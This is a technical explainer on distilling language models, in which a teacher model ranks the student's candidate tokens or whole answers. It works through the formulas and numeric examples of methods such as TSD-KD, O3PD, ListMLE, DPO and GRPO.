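# Training a student model on a teacher's ranking of the student's own outputs

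## What does it mean for a teacher to rank a student's own outputs?

In knowledge distillation, one machine learning model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is to keep most of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the running cost. In the standard form, known as probability matching, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. In a newer form, the student generates several candidates, which may be possible next words or complete answers. The teacher only ranks them, which gives the student much less to copy, and training pushes the student towards the same order.

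### Logits, temperature and distillation

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens matter: Canberra with a logit of 4, Sydney with 2 and Melbourne with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 63%, 23% and 14%. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. Near zero, the model almost always picks the top token. The order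 of the tokens is the same at every positive temperature.

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators on compressing many models into one. Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. Because the label "BMW" alone leaves this out, they trained the small model on the large model's whole distribution, and raised the temperature during training so that the tiny probabilities had some influence.

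They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the data used for the transfer. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its built-in bias against that digit. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

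### Three ways to measure a mismatch

Probability matching needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. Write $P$ for the teacher's distribution over the next token and $Q$ for the student's. The most common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric and so comes in two versions. The forward KL is

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

and it pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher might plausibly write. The reverse KL swaps the two distributions,

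$$D_{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

and it pushes the student to avoid whatever the teacher finds unlikely, so that the student tends to settle on a few of the teacher's favourite continuations. The generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with a mixture of the two, $M = \beta P + (1-\beta)Q$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$D_{JSD(\beta)}(P\|Q) = \beta\, D_{KL}(P\|M) + (1-\beta)\, D_{KL}(Q\|M)$$

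It behaves more like the forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and more like the reverse KL when $\beta$ is near 1. It stays finite even where the two distributions do not overlap.

The choice among these divergences matters mainly because a small student usually cannot copy the teacher exactly. All of them are zero if and only if the two distributions are identical, so a student that could match the teacher would reach the same optimum with any of them. With the forward KL, a small student may give probability to tokens that the teacher would almost never write, because it has to cover all of the teacher's options. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the student's text became less varied as they moved from the forward towards the reverse KL, and that the best divergence depended on the task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A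 Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, suggest the forward KL for translation, where acceptable outputs vary little, and the reverse KL for dialogue, where they vary a lot.

### Training on the student's own text

A divergence compares two predictions at one point in a text, and that text can come from any source. Early distillation of language models used a fixed collection of texts written by people or by the teacher. When the student is used, however, it continues its own writing. After one odd choice, it is continuing a passage unlike those it was trained on, so its next choice is likely to be worse.

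The problem is familiar from imitation learning, the field that trains machines to copy an expert's actions. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites the classic result for a learner with a small error rate $\epsilon$ on situations the expert produces. Over $n$ steps, the learner's total error can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to $\epsilon n^2$ instead of $\epsilon n$, because an early mistake leads to situations in which the learner keeps making mistakes. The remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

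On-policy distillation applies this remedy to language models. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its signal at each position, the student's weights change a little, and the updated student writes again. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, it improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning.

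One drawback is that the teacher has to read text it would never have written itself, including the student's mistakes. Song and Zheng report work on math problems in which a fixed teacher became less accurate at finishing a solution as the student's part of it grew longer. A teacher that only ranks candidates has the same difficulty, since it also scores them based on what the student has written so far.

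### Three levels of signal

How much information the teacher's signal contains is a separate matter from where the teacher gives it. *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (Han, Wu and Huang, 2026) distinguishes three levels of information. At the lowest, the student receives one chosen token, "Canberra". Ordinary training on teacher-written text works this way, although the token the teacher wrote may not be the one it rated highest. At the middle level, the student receives a ranking of candidates, with Canberra first, then Sydney, then Melbourne. At the highest, it receives the full probabilities, 84%, 11% and 4%.

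Sorting the probabilities gives the order, and the order gives the first choice, but neither step can be reversed. A nearly undecided teacher, at 40%, 35% and 25%, would produce the same order as the confident teacher in the example. Matching probabilities would give the student quite different targets in these two cases, while training on the order would give it the same target.

### Who proposes, what they propose, and who decides the order

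Methods that train on a teacher's ranking differ in three choices, which are easy to confuse.

One difference between methods is who chooses the candidates to be ranked. *Explain in Your Own Words* (Kim and Baek, 2026) leaves this to the student. Its method, Token-Selective Dual Knowledge Distillation (TSD-KD), takes the student's most probable next tokens and has the teacher re-order them. Tokens the teacher prefers are left out unless the student listed them. In O3PD, an order-only method from Han and colleagues, the teacher lists its own top tokens and the student learns their order. Both methods are on-policy because the student writes the text so far. But only TSD-KD has the teacher rank the student's own outputs in the full sense, since in O3PD the candidates come from the teacher.

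Even the best ordering of the student's list does not help much if every token on it is a bad continuation. Kim and Baek acknowledge this and, for hard questions, add a selective form of probability matching to the ranking. O3PD avoids the problem by showing the student options it might never have produced, which is closer to ordinary distillation.

The teacher can also rank either single tokens or complete answers. A token-level ranking orders possible next tokens at one position, so a 500-token answer can produce up to 500 rankings. An answer-level ranking orders several complete answers to the same prompt. It depends on the whole of each answer, including whether the conclusion follows, but it doesn't show where the worse answer went wrong. The best-known way to train on answer-level rankings is direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed for the preferences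 of human judges (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

The last choice is how to produce the ranking. A likelihood ranking sorts the candidates by the probability the teacher assigns to each, without prompting it for a judgment. In a judged ranking, the teacher or a separate reward model trained to score answers judges which candidate is better. Xu and colleagues describe several judged rankings. In one, a language model writes pairs of responses and a model then ranks them for harmlessness. In another, the UltraFeedback dataset, various models write the candidates and GPT-4 scores them on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so the candidates need not come from the student or the teacher.

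Ranking outputs by likelihood requires access to the probabilities the teacher assigns to them, which the owners of commercial models often keep private. Asking the teacher to judge the outputs requires only its text responses.

A teacher's likelihoods can also disagree with its judgments when it is asked to compare outputs. A likelihood measures how probable the teacher is to write something, which is not always how good it is. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but should not assert it half of the time. A teacher trained on human writing might give the misconception a higher probability than the truth, yet pick the true statement when asked to compare the two. Kim and Baek describe their teacher as preferring the candidate that makes for better reasoning, but their method sorts the candidates by logits.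 How closely that order matches the quality of the reasoning depends on how good the teacher is at the task.

### From scores to orderings

To train on a ranking, one needs a formula that connects the student's scores with the chance of a given order. Two are in common use. The Bradley-Terry model covers pairs. If items $i$ and $j$ have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

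$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_i)+\exp(s_j)}$$

which depends only on the difference $s_i - s_j$. With equal scores the result is one half, and with a lead of 1 it is about 0.73. The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a list of $k$ items by treating the ranking as a series of choices. One picks the winner from the whole list, then the runner-up from those that remain, and so on. If $\pi(1)$ is the item in first place, $\pi(2)$ the item in second place and so forth, then

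$$P(\pi) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(s_{\pi(j)})}{\sum_{\ell=j}^{k}\exp(s_{\pi(\ell)})}$$

For $k=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

Suppose the student in the Australian example favours Sydney, with logits of 3 for Sydney, 2 for Canberra and 1 for Melbourne. Token-level methods can use these logits directly as scores, because the softmax denominator is the same for every token and cancels out. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Canberra has a 27% chance of beating Sydney. Under the Plackett-Luce formula, the teacher's complete order of Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne has a probability of 0.245 × 0.881 × 1, or about 22%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which raises Canberra's logit relative to the others. The calculation uses the teacher's order but not its logits.

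The first factor in the formula, 0.245, is the student's softmax probability for Canberra among the three. The usual loss for training on a single correct label is therefore a relaxed Plackett-Luce loss that covers only the first place, as *PLD* (2025), a paper on distilling image classifiers, points out.

The study of comparisons and rankings is older than language models. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a statistical theory of paired comparisons in 1927, and in the same decade the mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. R. Duncan Luce published his work on choice in 1959, and Robin Plackett published his on permutations in 1975. Chess ratings use the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, and search engine researchers have long trained systems on orderings of documents.

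### In what sense the supervision is weak

Kim and Baek call the teacher's re-ranking a "weak form of feedback". "Weak supervision" is an established term in machine learning, and Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* divides it into three types. Supervision is incomplete when only some training examples have labels, inexact when the labels are coarser than one would like, and inaccurate when some labels are wrong. A ranking fits the inexact type best, but only loosely, since Zhou's main example of that type is a label that applies to a whole group of items without showing which of them justify it. *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (2026) offers a more direct precedent. Its list of recognised weak labels includes comparisons that show which of two examples is more likely to belong to a class.

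A ranking is coarse because it leaves out two things. The first is the size of the gaps between outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) criticizes the Bradley-Terry model, as applied to whole answers, for giving the probability that one response is preferred to another but not the extent of the preference. If judges sometimes disagree, one can estimate the gap in scores from the share of wins over many comparisons, as chess ratings do. A likelihood ranking doesn't allow this, because the same teacher reading the same text will produce the same order every time.

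A ranking can also omit the teacher's best answer. If the teacher ranks Sydney above Melbourne as the capital of Australia, the student learns which of the two the teacher prefers, but it doesn't learn about Canberra unless Canberra was on the list. This problem arises only when the student or a third party proposes the candidates. In O3PD, the top item on the list is the teacher's own first choice, so the student does learn the teacher's best answer, and the signal is weak only because it omits the margins.

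None of this requires a weak teacher, although the word "weak" can suggest one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call a supervisor "weak" when it is less capable than its student. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and what it could achieve with correct labels. Those labels were weak in Zhou's third sense, because many of them were wrong. The ranking methods normally pair a strong teacher with a coarse signal instead. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, the teacher was always the larger model, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters against 1.7, 4 or 8 billion for the student. A ranking can still be both coarse and wrong, as when a capable teacher reads a solution in which the student has already made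 a mistake and puts the candidates in the wrong order.

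## How does a teacher rank the student's candidate words?

In both TSD-KD and O3PD, the student first generates an answer to a prompt, and the teacher then computes its own next-token logits at each position in that answer. TSD-KD uses these logits to rank tokens that the student proposed, while O3PD uses them to select and rank the tokens the teacher scores highest. Both methods need a teacher and a student with the same vocabulary, and in each paper the two models come from the same family.

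### Where in the answer TSD-KD ranks

TSD-KD ranks candidates only in the opening stretch of the answer, which Kim and Baek call the opener. They find its end by measuring the student's entropy, a standard measure of how undecided a probability distribution is. At position $t$ the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the confident teacher in the Australian example, at 84%, 11% and 4%, has an entropy of about 0.52. The undecided one, at 40%, 35% and 25%, has an entropy of about 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

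To find the opener, TSD-KD adds up the student's entropies from the first token onwards and stops at the first position $m$ where the running total reaches 10% of the total for the whole answer of $L$ tokens:

$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{m} H_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t} \ge 0.1$$

Suppose a 200-token answer has a total entropy of 60, or 0.3 per token on average. If the first ten tokens average 0.6, the running total reaches 6 after those ten tokens, so the opener covers only 5% of the text.

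Kim and Baek chose this rule after plotting the student's entropy along its answers. Tokens with several times the mean entropy tended to come early. Earlier research on reinforcement learning had described such tokens as branching points, where the reasoning can go several ways. Kim and Baek therefore want the teacher to influence the first decisions and the student to write the rest itself. But the rule is only a rough way to find branching points. The opener includes every token before the cutoff, even those with low entropy, and it misses any branching point that comes later, such as a decision halfway through a proof to split the problem into cases.

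In one variant, the cutoff depends on the prompt's difficulty. Kim and Baek subtract the teacher's average entropy from the student's and apply the sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They average the result over five prompts and set the cutoff at 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, depending on which quarter of the range the average falls in. If the two models are equally certain, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the cutoff is 15%, so the cutoff drops to the usual 10% only when the student is more certain than the teacher. The variant's overall results were similar to those of the fixed cutoff.

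### Sorting the student's ten candidates

At each position in the opener, TSD-KD lists the ten tokens with the highest student logits, and the teacher sorts those ten by its own logits. Let $u_{t,i}$ be the student's logit for the candidate that the teacher puts in place $i$ at position $t$, with $i$ running from 1 to $k = 10$. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the teacher's order, summed over the opener:

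$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\log\left(e^{u_{t,i}} + e^{u_{t,i+1}} + \dots + e^{u_{t,k}}\right) - u_{t,i}\right]$$

The logarithm turns the Plackett-Luce product into a sum over places. The formula uses the teacher's logits only to determine which candidate goes in which place.

A small example uses three candidates instead of ten. The student has written "To solve x + 3 = 5, we", and its most likely next words are "add" with a logit of 2.5, "subtract" with 2 and "divide" with 0.5. The teacher ranks them "subtract", "add", "divide". The student's logits give "subtract" a 35% chance of coming first and "add" an 88% chance of beating "divide" for second place. The whole order therefore has a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.18. If training raised the logit of "subtract" to 3.5 and left the other two unchanged, the loss would fall to 0.48.

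Training on the teacher's ranking changes the student's weights but not the answer the student has already written. If the student wrote "add" at this position, the teacher next ranks continuations of "we add", even though it ranked "subtract" higher. The correction only affects answers the student writes after the update.

### Ranking words as a way of ranking partial answers

Kim and Baek describe the teacher as comparing pieces of reasoning. In their example, the student has two ways to continue, "To solve x+3=5, we subtract 5" and "To solve x+3=5, we subtract 3", and the teacher prefers the second. The algorithm, however, compares only the next tokens, "5" and "3". Kim and Baek prove that the two comparisons are equivalent if the score of a partial answer is its log-probability.

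Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a partial answer of $t$ tokens. Its score is

$$r(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\log p(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})$$

where $y_{<s}$ stands for the tokens before position $s$. Now take two partial answers, $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(2)}$, that are the same except for their last token. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the first beats the second depends only on the difference between their scores. All the terms for the shared tokens cancel, which leaves the log-probabilities of the two last tokens. Each of these is a logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for both and cancels too:

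$$r(x,y^{(1)}) - r(x,y^{(2)}) = z_t^{(1)} - z_t^{(2)}$$

The chance that one partial answer beats the other therefore equals the chance that its last token beats the other's. If the student's logits are 1.2 for "5" and 0.7 for "3", then "subtract 3" has a 38% chance of beating "subtract 5" by either calculation. The teacher likewise gives a partial answer a higher probability whenever it gives that answer's last token a higher logit. For lists of more than two partial answers, the shared terms cancel in every factor of the Plackett-Luce formula.

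This result makes the method faster, because it can compare partial answers without scoring each one from the beginning. But the result follows from defining the score as a likelihood, and it does not show that the teacher's ranking accounts for where a partial answer leads. An unusual first step that makes a short solution possible will rank low if the teacher would rarely write it. The student also continues from only one token at each position, so the method never tests how the alternatives would have turned out. The proof does not extend to two complete answers written separately, because these usually differ in many tokens and the difference between their scores does not reduce to a single pair of logits.

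### The two companion terms

The ranking loss is one of three terms that TSD-KD minimises together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The matching term is probability matching with a weight at each position. It covers the whole answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma\!\left(\frac{H_t^S - H_t^T}{\tau}\right) D_{JSD(\beta)}(P_t\|Q_t)$$

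Here $H_t^S$ and $H_t^T$ are the student's and the teacher's entropies, $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the teacher's and the student's distributions, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight responds to the entropy gap. Kim and Baek set $\beta$ to 0.9, close to the reverse KL. With $\tau = 1$, the weight is 0.86 when the student's entropy is 1.8 higher than the teacher's, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.14 when the teacher's is 1.8 higher.

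This term is meant for hard questions, where all of the student's candidates may be wrong. Kim and Baek give it more weight at positions where the student is unsure and the teacher is sure, so that the teacher has less influence where the student is already confident. A confident mistake therefore gets less weight than a hesitant one. When the student is almost certain, its entropy is near zero and cannot be much higher than the teacher's. The weight is then about one half at most, and lower if the teacher is unsure, although the divergence may be large.

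They also argue that the weighting strengthens updates early in training, when the student is unsure of most tokens, and weakens them later. Their analysis assumes the forward KL for mathematical convenience, so it applies only loosely to a method that uses something close to the reverse KL.

The entropy term doesn't use the teacher. TSD-KD picks the 10% of answer tokens where the student's entropy is highest and trains the student to lower their average entropy, so that it commits more firmly to one option. Kim and Baek cite earlier findings that this improves reasoning in language models, and they expect it to keep the student confident while the teacher's signals change its behaviour. On its own, the term would tend to reinforce whatever the student already favoured, even when it was wrong, so the other two terms are needed to move the student towards better options.

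The ranking loss has more influence than the value of $\alpha$ suggests, because it is a sum over positions while the other two terms are averages. With an opener of 30 tokens, a weight of 0.1 on the sum equals a weight of 3 on the average. But the student in TSD-KD learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its rankings, so the performance of the complete method does not show how well ranking works by itself.

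### O3PD and the order of neighbouring tokens

Han and colleagues designed O3PD to train only on the order in which the teacher ranks tokens. The student writes up to 1,024 tokens, and at every position the teacher ranks its own eight most probable next tokens. Training then compares each token in the ranking with the one directly below it.

Let $z_{t,(i)}$ be the student's logit for the token that the teacher puts in place $i$ at position $t$. The student's lead for that token over the next one is $\Delta_{t,i} = z_{t,(i)} - z_{t,(i+1)}$, and the Bradley-Terry chance that it wins is $\sigma(\Delta_{t,i})$. For an answer of $L$ tokens and a list of $K = 8$, the loss is

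$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adj}} = -\frac{1}{L(K-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\log\sigma(\Delta_{t,i})$$

A list of eight tokens contains 28 pairs, but the seven neighbouring pairs are enough to fix the order. If the first token scores higher than the second, and the second higher than the third, the first also scores higher than the third. The same reasoning gives the order of all 21 pairs that aren't neighbours.

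The seven comparisons between neighbouring tokens guarantee the full ranking only when all seven are right. Suppose the student's logits for the teacher's first to eighth tokens are 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Only one neighbouring pair, the fourth and fifth tokens, is in the wrong order, yet 16 of the 28 possible pairs are reversed, because each of the teacher's top four tokens scores below all of the bottom four. The loss penalizes the one wrong neighbouring pair heavily, since that pair contributes 7.0 before averaging, against 0.3 for each of the others. But it never directly compares tokens that are further apart, such as the first and the eighth.

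Han and colleagues tried three other losses that also use only the teacher's order:

| Loss | Comparisons for a list of eight | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent logistic (the default) | 7 neighbouring pairs | Equal |
| Logistic | All 28 pairs | Equal |
| Top-weighted logistic | All 28 pairs | 1 divided by the rank of the higher token |
| ListMLE | 7 successive choices, each from the tokens still left | Equal |

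In the top-weighted version, a pair led by the teacher's first choice counts seven times as much as the pair led by its seventh. ListMLE applies TSD-KD's Plackett-Luce loss to the teacher's list and averages it over the seven choices. In Han and colleagues' comparison, all four losses beat probability matching, and the adjacent loss and ListMLE performed almost equally well. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter less than the other differences between TSD-KD and O3PD, especially who proposes the list.

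### What the student's list and the teacher's list leave out

In the earlier example, "To solve x + 3 = 5, we", suppose the teacher's top three next words are "subtract", "isolate" and "add", in that order, and the student's logits for them are 2, −1 and 2.5. "Isolate" is a good choice, since the sentence could go on to isolate x, but it is not among the student's top three, so the student learns nothing about it from TSD-KD's ranking loss. With O3PD's ranking loss, the comparison between "subtract" and "isolate" has a loss of only 0.05, because the student already has those two in the right order, while the comparison between "isolate" and "add", which the student has in the wrong order, has a loss of 3.53. Training therefore raises the logit of "isolate", a word the student would hardly ever have written.

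The same limitation affects probability matching when it covers only a short list. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) restricts the reverse KL to the student's 16 likeliest tokens and notes that this never directly raises the probability of a teacher token outside the list. Song and Zheng describe a more extreme case, in which the teacher scores only the token the student wrote. Lowering the probability of a bad token does not identify a good replacement, and it does little to directly raise an alternative that is very unlikely under the student. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) combines the two kinds of list. On text the student wrote, it uses the student's top tokens to correct options the student is already likely to produce. On selected text the teacher wrote, it uses the teacher's top tokens, which can introduce new options.

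How much a student's list misses depends on the measure used. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an overlap ratio, the share of tokens that appear in both models' top-$k$ lists, and treats a low ratio as a sign that the models favour different continuations. But *SWE-OPD* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, found that two models can agree closely on the tokens that matter even when the overlap is modest. With a student of 9 billion parameters and a teacher of 27 billion, the two lists of 128 tokens overlapped by only 62.1% on average. Yet the student's top four tokens held 98.4% of the teacher's probability, and its top 64 held 99.95%, so most of the teacher's tokens that the student missed were ones the teacher would rarely have written.

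This suggests that a list of ten student tokens, as in TSD-KD, will usually contain the token the teacher would write. But the figures are averages over all positions, and many tokens are easy to predict, so a list could still omit the right token at the few hard positions where the student most needs help. *SWE-OPD* measured these figures after almost 200 training steps, with a student a third of its teacher's size. The student in Kim and Baek's main experiment was about a ninth of its teacher's size, so its list may omit the teacher's token more often.

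A list from the teacher has the opposite weakness, because it can omit the student's top-ranked tokens. Suppose the student ranks "add" first and the teacher's eight tokens do not include it. O3PD's loss then orders those eight tokens among themselves but has no term for "add", so it does not directly push "add" below any of them. TSD-KD's list always includes the student's top-ranked tokens, so the teacher can move a bad one to the bottom. TSD-KD is therefore better suited to demoting bad tokens that the student ranks highly, and O3PD to introducing tokens that the student ranks too low. The difference is less strict in practice, because all tokens share the same network and a change made for one token can alter the logits of others.

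### Earlier ranking losses

The idea of training on an order comes from search engines and recommender systems, which have to sort documents or products. Older methods scored items one at a time or compared them in pairs. *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) introduced ListMLE, which trains a model to give the correct order of a list a high Plackett-Luce probability. The paper showed that the ListMLE loss keeps falling as the better of two items scores further above the other, while two earlier losses for whole lists could penalise a model for being too confident in a correct order. TSD-KD's ranking term is the ListMLE loss with the student's logits as the scores and the teacher's order in place of the correct one.

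Tang and Wang (2018), in *Ranking Distillation*, used a large recommender model to help train a small one. Their loss raises the student's scores for the items at the top of the teacher's list, but in the form given by Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *RD-Suite*, it ignores the order among those items. *RankDistil* (2021) added the order. It also penalises the student for giving high scores to items that the teacher ranks low. This addresses the weakness of a short teacher's list, and it is possible because the Plackett-Luce denominators include every item in the collection, not just the top few. As Qin and colleagues describe it, the method also draws several orders at random according to the teacher's scores. Two items with nearly equal scores will swap places from one draw to the next, which shows roughly how close their scores are. TSD-KD and O3PD use one fixed order, which does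 not contain this information.

Qin and colleagues doubted that the teacher's order was enough, since its scores might also help the student. They compared several losses on MSMARCO, a large collection of search queries, using a measure that runs up to 100 and rewards a model for placing a relevant document near the top. The teacher scored 43.6, and a student trained without it scored 40.0. RankDistil reached 41.3. A loss over all pairs that used only the teacher's order reached 42.0, and the best loss that also used the teacher's scores reached 42.4. In this test, most of the improvement came from the order, and the scores added a little.

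Researchers on image classification took up ranking for a different reason. Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*, observed that the forward KL weights each class by the teacher's probability. Most classes have a tiny probability, so the student learns little about how they relate to one another. A student can even have a smaller KL divergence than another and still pick the wrong class. Their remedy uses Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two orders. Over $C$ classes it is

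$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{C(C-1)/2}$$

This $\tau$, which is unrelated to the one in TSD-KD's weighting, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If two lists of three differ by one swap of neighbours, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so $\tau$ is one third. Counting pairs provides no gradient for training, so Guan and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth function of the differences in logits and added the result to the usual KL loss. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, this improved on ordinary distillation by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points for all five teacher-student pairs in their main comparison.

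*PLD* goes further and does without a separate KL term. Its target order puts the correct label first, even if the teacher disagrees, and then lists the other classes by the teacher's logits. The loss is a Plackett-Luce loss in which each choice has a weight equal to the teacher's probability for the class in that place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLD}} = \sum_{k=1}^{C} q^T_{\pi(k)}\left[-s_{\pi(k)} + \log\sum_{\ell=k}^{C}\exp(s_{\pi(\ell)})\right]$$

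$s$ stands for the student's logits, $q^T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $\pi$ for the target order. With equal weights, the loss would be ListMLE up to a constant factor. When the teacher is confident, with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, the first place dominates the loss, which is then close to ordinary training on the correct label. On ImageNet, PLD was on average about one percentage point more accurate than standard distillation.

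An image classifier has a fixed set of classes and a correct label for each training image. A language model has a much larger vocabulary, its plausible next tokens change at every position, and there is usually no single correct token when the student is writing its own text. Han and colleagues add that earlier ranking losses for classifiers generally kept a KL term or weights based on the teacher's confidence. PLD has such weights, and the loss of Guan and colleagues has the KL term. TSD-KD is similar to Guan and colleagues' loss because it trains on both a ranking and the teacher's probabilities, while O3PD does not train on the probabilities.

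## How does a teacher rank the student's whole answers?

In answer-level ranking, the student writes several complete answers to the same prompt, and the teacher then compares them. The teacher can therefore consider how each choice of words affected the rest of the answer, which token-level methods don't test.

### The training loop

Each round starts with a batch of prompts. The current student writes several answers to each, often two to eight, at a temperature high enough to make them differ. Suppose the prompt is "Which city is Australia's capital, and why?" and the student writes three answers. Answer A names Canberra and explains that it was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Answer B names Canberra without a reason, and answer C names Sydney because it is the largest city. The teacher ranks them A, B, C. Training makes A more probable relative to the others, and the updated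 student writes new answers for the next round.

In offline training, the student writes all its answers at the start, the teacher ranks them once, and the student trains on this fixed set. This is simpler to run, but as the student changes, the ranked answers become less like the ones it now writes. In online training, the teacher ranks new answers from the student throughout training. With both methods, the teacher can only choose among answers the student has written.

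### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to a frozen earlier copy of itself, the reference model. With a reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training maximises

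$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the Jensen-Shannon divergence.)

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the model that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

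$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the student in place of $p^*$ gives a loss for a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$:

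$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The student and the reference model start out identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the winner about 7.4 times as probable as before and the loser about a twentieth as probable, the logarithms become 2 and −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the student then gives the winner a 62% chance of beating the loser, and the loss is 0.47.

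The teacher contributes only the choice of winner to this formula. Because the loss depends on a difference, it can fall even while the winner becomes less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. In *CoTD-PO*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2025) saw both probabilities tend to fall when they used SimPO, a similar pairwise loss without a reference model. They stabilised training by adding an ordinary loss on the winning answers.

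### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses a score for every answer in a group. It compares each score with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. For $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the result is the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

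Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. When the score covers the whole answer, every token gets the same advantage, so if a good answer contains a faulty step, training reinforces that step too. As in DPO, a penalty limits how far the student moves from a reference model.

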